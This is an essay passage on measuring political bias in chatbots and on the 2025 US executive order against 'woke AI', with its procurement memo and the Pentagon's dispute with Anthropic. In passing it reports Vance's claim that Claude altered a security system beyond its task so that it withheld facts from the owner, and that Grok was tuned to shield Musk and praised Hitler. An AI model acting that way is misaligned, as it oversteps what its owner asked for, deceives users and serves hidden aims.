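For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts to compare its models with competitors'. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as a defence of Democratic health policy and a defence of Republican health policy. A model scores high for even-handedness if both replies are equally thorough and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

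Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in roughly this sense, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Anthropic also tested Claude with a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation) that told it to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Still, Gemini scored highest, which is hard to reconcile with a test rigged for Claude. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the results were broadly similar. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic attributes this to pairs of replies in which one was polite but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs, while Claude marked them down.

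Anthropic's score doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that writes better essays for conservatives loses as many points as one that writes better essays for liberals, so Llama 4's 66% isn't evidence that it leans left.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Wulfsohn (2026) reported the results for Fox News in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Grok 4.3 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time and only left-leaning arguments the other 7%.

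The Decoder objected that giving both sides would distort the facts on some topics, because the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. That may be true of some questions, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.5's support for higher taxes on the wealthy or its opposition to the death penalty. Rozado had wanted chatbots to take no side on questions like these.

Research outside the United States has found a similar but weaker lean. A Danish team used a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election and found popular chatbots to be centrist or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

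### Why the rankings disagree

OpenAI does badly in all four comparisons below, but Google and xAI change places.

| | Rozado, rank among 20 models (1 = least biased) | Stanford and Dartmouth, slant seen by users | Anthropic, even-handedness | Washington Post, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 2b 1st, Gemma 7b 16th, Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th, Gemini 1.5 Flash 20th | Least | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 7% |
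| xAI | Grok Beta 2nd | Second most | Grok 4 96% | Grok 4.3 40% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 10th, GPT-4 Turbo 15th, GPT-4o 17th | Most | GPT-5 89% | GPT-5.5 80% |

The results differ partly because each test used different versions of the models, and Google may well have made Gemini more balanced between 1.5 and 3.1. Another reason is that the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers averaged all of a company's models, whereas Rozado ranked each model separately, and Google had models at both ends of his list.

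The methods also reward different behaviour. A chatbot that answers every political question with a careful case for each side will do very well with the Post and probably with ordinary users. Rozado's phrase count gives no credit for this balance if both cases use vocabulary that Democrats favour, and his questionnaires give none because they press the model to pick an option. When Brookings pressed models to choose, Gemini refused throughout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused repeatedly. A researcher can treat such refusals as neutral, count them as a failure to help, or keep asking until the model answers, and this choice changes how models that often refuse are ranked.

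Claude's position also depends on the method. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by the software company Promptfoo, which gave models 2,500 political statements and found Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral, though still left of centre. In the Post's test, a later Opus gave left-leaning arguments alone slightly more often than Grok and far more often than Gemini.

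Two tests gave conflicting results for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab built on what it calls conservative principles. On the Pew quiz that Brookings used, Arya scored as a "faith and flag conservative", the position furthest to the right. In the Post's test, it gave exclusively left-leaning arguments half the time, twelve times as often as exclusively right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or its fine-tuning may have taught Arya to answer quiz questions as a conservative would but changed its writing much less.

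## Rufo and the executive order, July 2025 to December 2026

In January 2025 Rozado advised the new administration against mandating neutrality. On 23 July, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which makes neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Christopher Rufo, a Manhattan Institute writer, helped with the order.

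Rufo wrote in City Journal that week that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had contacted him several weeks earlier to ask how to define "woke AI" and which principles would keep the government from buying it. Sacks credited him publicly, writing on X that when people asked how to define "woke", he had told them "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo". AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) quotes the post and Rufo's reply that he had also helped "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems". According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, designed the order, so Rufo appears to have been more a consultant on its central definition than its author.

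### What the order requires

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires language models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is ...".

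The order's second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model can therefore still write a one-sided speech for a user who asks for one. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents.

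The introduction to the order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and defines it to include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Its first example is the Gemini episode, though it doesn't name Gemini. It attributes the altered Popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings to training that put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. Google had acknowledged tuning for variety, but said its failure to exempt historical requests was a mistake. The example is also an awkward fit for the order's principles, which bind agencies only when they buy language models, because Google's feature drew its pictures with a separate image model. Each agency decides whether to apply the principles to image models.

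If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, an agency that cancels the contract for that reason can charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The order says that government "should be hesitant to regulate" in the private market.

Rufo's summary of the order was stricter than its text. He wrote that Washington would not do business with companies whose models incorporate concepts like critical race theory. Those concepts come from the definition of DEI in the order's introduction, not from either of its two principles. He also left out the exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see.

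### Can a model with chosen values be neutral?

Rufo argued that AI companies deliberately choose their models' values and cannot avoid doing so, whether they write the values down or leave them implicit. The federal government is often the largest customer of big technology companies, so its contract terms will influence what they build for everyone else.

Developers make choices that affect a model's politics, as RightWingGPT showed, but they can choose some of its values without choosing its political lean, which can also arise by accident. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), AI scholars saw no proof that anyone had intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers.

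The harder problem for Rufo's argument is that if, as he says, every model has to embody somebody's values, "neutral" would seem to mean only the values the buyer prefers. Rufo also wanted models aligned with "America's national interests", which made the problem worse because Americans disagree about what those are. Brookings shared his premise, holding that developers cannot eliminate political bias entirely, but it drew nearly the opposite lesson and warned against demands for conservative values presented as neutrality.

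I think the best reply is that neutrality is a value about how to treat people who disagree, and a developer can choose it without taking a side, as a judge does by giving both parties equal time. Whatever the developer believes, a model can be tested for neutrality by swapping the sides in a prompt, as Anthropic's paired prompts do. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, writing in Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem*, called freedom from ideological bias "an impossible objective, but not an unreasonable one". She wrote that a chatbot can approximate it by declining political questions, presenting several viewpoints, labelling biased output or treating similar requests consistently.

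This reply works best when everyone agrees that a question is open, and less well when people dispute whether it is. The order contains examples of such disputes. It counts "unconscious bias" as a DEI concept, yet whether people have biases they are unaware of is at least partly an empirical question. A model that avoided the subject to stay neutral might fail the truth-seeking principle. In such cases, under the order, the head of the agency buying the model has to decide where fact ends and ideology begins. This may be why Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, saw an urgent need for a clear, consistent and practical definition.

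Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told AP News that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda", only an undisclosed one. This reading mostly avoids the difficulty and fits Rufo's premise well, because a company that cannot avoid choosing values can still publish them. But the sentence requiring "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no exception for disclosure, so a cautious company might not want to rely on Chilson's reading.

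His reading would also help Anthropic, the company that Rufo criticised most. McMullan and Frazier (2026) report in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a stand-alone document of values that they use in training. Rufo treated Anthropic's constitution as evidence of ideology, but the company could use it to help show that it complies with the order.

### What Anthropic's constitution contains

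Rufo wrote that this constitution drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on "several concepts borrowed from critical race theory". He concluded that Anthropic had "what many consider the most left-wing-biased AI".

The constitution in force when Rufo wrote dated from 2023. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces all 58 of its principles, most of which are instructions for choosing the best of several possible answers. Rufo was right about the UN, since the first eight principles paraphrase the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including its protections for property, free expression and religion.

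Rufo was mostly wrong about critical race theory, a school of legal thought about how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality. The constitution doesn't name it or any other concept in the order's definition of DEI. The closest match is a principle that favours answers with fewer stereotypes, "including fewer microaggressions". The psychiatrist Chester Pierce coined the word "microaggression" for a small everyday slight against a member of a minority, and critical race theorists later adopted it. Four more principles favour answers unlikely to offend people from non-Western, poorer or less capitalistic societies. Concern for foreign readers is not critical race theory, though a conservative could reasonably ask why these audiences get special mention. Other principles discourage "preachy" or condescending answers. Rufo quoted none of the 58 principles, and the only support in them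 for his claim of "several concepts" is the word "microaggressions".

A critic could more fairly have cited the same document to argue that Anthropic's list of principles gave political balance less attention than the public wanted. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and turned the results into an alternative constitution of 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and included a principle favouring balanced information that "reflects all sides of a situation". Anthropic's 58 principles include no equivalent.

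Even that would not show how Claude behaved in 2025, because the constitution was only one part of its training. Anthropic had been training Claude against political bias since early 2024, according to a correction in Fortune (2025). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a 79-page text that explains its reasoning, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes.

Rufo cited a reputation for "the most left-wing-biased AI" but gave no measurement to support it. Rozado had published measurements in January. Of his 20 conversational models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the sixth least biased, Claude 3 Opus the eighth and Claude 3 Haiku the thirteenth. City Journal itself had called Claude almost neutral in 2024. Rozado did find a leftward tilt in all of them, and Anthropic had released newer models by July 2025. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4, readily answered the political quizzes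 that Wirtschafter gave it, whereas its successor refused. This shows that Sonnet 4 was more opinionated, but not that it was the most left-wing model. The Promptfoo test put Claude Opus 4, a model of the same generation, closest to neutral.

### Three views of government action

City Journal's 2024 article had predicted that companies would make less ideological models if AI stayed "relatively free of government interference and centralization". Sixteen months later, in the same magazine, Rufo welcomed the government's role in changing the industry.

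A purchasing rule is partly consistent with the earlier warning, because no company has to sell to the government. But the White House commitments of 2023 were also voluntary, and City Journal still treated them as interference, complaining that official priorities had entered a commercial product. Rufo wanted to use the same mechanism for different priorities, and expected federal contracts to "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". He could answer that demanding neutrality, unlike demanding diversity, doesn't favour a side. That depends on who defines neutrality, and here an administration campaigning against DEI wrote the definition.

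Rozado's position was between the two. The order follows his suggestion that governments use procurement to demand transparency and less bias, but not his advice to rely on independent bodies for monitoring. It makes officials the judges of neutrality, which he had called "inherently fraught".

The order also rests on Rufo's diagnosis more than on Rozado's. It prohibits developers from intentionally encoding judgments. Rozado repeatedly warned that the lean he measured might be accidental, so a model could score left of centre on all his tests without breaking that rule.

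There is no direct evidence that Rozado's work influenced the order. The order cites no study, Rufo's article doesn't mention Rozado, and Sacks credited Rufo. AP News traced the ideas to more than a year of podcasts and posts by Sacks and other venture capitalists, much of it about Gemini's images. Officials may well have known of Rozado's report, which the Manhattan Institute had promoted alongside the administration's AI investment plans. But the administration didn't need a study of chatbots to want to use federal contracts against an ideology, and it was already using them against DEI programmes.

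### From the order to contracts

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 120 days to tell agencies how to apply it. The office's director issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memo M-26-04. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restated both of the order's principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second.

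Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, its data or the wider system, typically with training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

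This is a fairly light burden, since large developers already publish most of the required documents. The memo sets no maximum level of bias and does not require agencies to test models themselves. Hickok (2026) criticised it in the online legal magazine Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a real weakness because companies' rankings change so much from one method to another, and a vendor can report the test on which its model does best.

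The Pentagon issued its templates on 20 October 2026, seven months after the deadline for updating purchasing rules. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, lists a form for deciding how much transparency a purchase needs, standard wording on which documents bidders must supply, and contract clauses. John Tenaglia, the official who sent out the templates, called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording.

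### Objections to the order

Critics first attacked the order for its vagueness. According to The New Republic, the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, argued in August 2025 that such a vague standard acts as a constant threat, because companies will over-comply rather than test what it means. The budget office's memo has since clarified the paperwork, but it gives companies much less help in judging which answers an official might call ideological.

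Another objection is that the order singles out one ideology. It names only DEI, all its examples concern race or gender, and Axios reported that Sacks described DEI as the main target. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* presents the order as part of a wider effort to end DEI programmes. However, the principle itself mentions DEI only as an example, so the rule should apply equally to a model with a right-wing slant.

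Grok is an obvious case for checking this. The New Republic cites a PolitiFact review of four occasions on which Grok had been adjusted to match Elon Musk's beliefs, including an instruction not to name him as a leading spreader of misinformation. In July 2025 Grok also praised Hitler for most of a day. A couple of months later its maker, xAI, received the cheapest deal in the government's AI purchasing programme. Wirtschafter saw no effort by the Pentagon to move Grok towards neutrality. This is good evidence of uneven political attention, but showing that officials excused Grok from a requirement they imposed on others would require the contract files.

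The most serious objection to the order is that it pressures companies to censor themselves. Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, told AP News that it resembled China's use of state power against disfavoured views, in a "softer but still coercive" form. Senator Markey called the order unconstitutional in a letter to Google's chief executive and urged the company to fight it (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Chilson rejected the comparison with China, where the regulator approves models before release and makes companies filter out banned subjects. The American order neither requires nor forbids particular answers.

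The main legal defence of the order is that the government may set terms for what it buys. McMullan and Frazier thought that a law forcing every developer to ban "wokeness" in its constitution would probably violate the First Amendment, but that the government has more freedom as a customer. They relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion, though clinics could still give that counselling outside the funded project. By analogy, the order is easiest to defend if a company can sell a neutral version to agencies and offer the public whatever it likes. Rufo hoped that federal terms would change the whole industry, which is much closer to what the critics fear.

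### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that his department's AI "will not be woke". He then told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing the military to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" or be designated a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the Pentagon made the designation formal in early March.

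The disagreement was about what the military could do with Claude, not about Claude's political answers. The budget office's memo would not have covered Claude's work on classified systems. Wirtschafter found it ironic that the government was excluding one of the models that had best avoided political positions in her tests. Conservatives also objected. National Review called the designation "boneheaded" and argued that it would deter investment without making supply chains safer.

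Judge Rita Lin called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The New Republic, and the two sides later reached an agreement. Her words suggest a limit to the argument that government may buy what it likes. An agency can turn down a product that doesn't meet its terms, but it can't use its buying power to punish a company for its speech.

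### Beyond federal purchasing

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that covers the private market. Under the statement, companies that advertise their chatbots as accurate could be deceiving customers if they steer the chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". This partly resembles the disclosure law that Rozado thought both parties might support, but the commission would have to decide case by case which objectives are ideological. The New Republic pointed out that the statement's only example of a company that might be tempted to steer its chatbot this way was Anthropic, based on a Fox News story about one employee. xAI appeared only in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy.

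Vice President JD Vance took up the theme in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive, and would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat", according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, replied that Musk was the one developer who had been caught doing this.

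Like Rufo, Vance inferred a model's politics from its makers' values. His one example was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so it could not report an intruder's race or gender. If that happened as he described, his complaint would be stronger than one based on a political quiz score, because the software would be withholding a plain fact from its owner.
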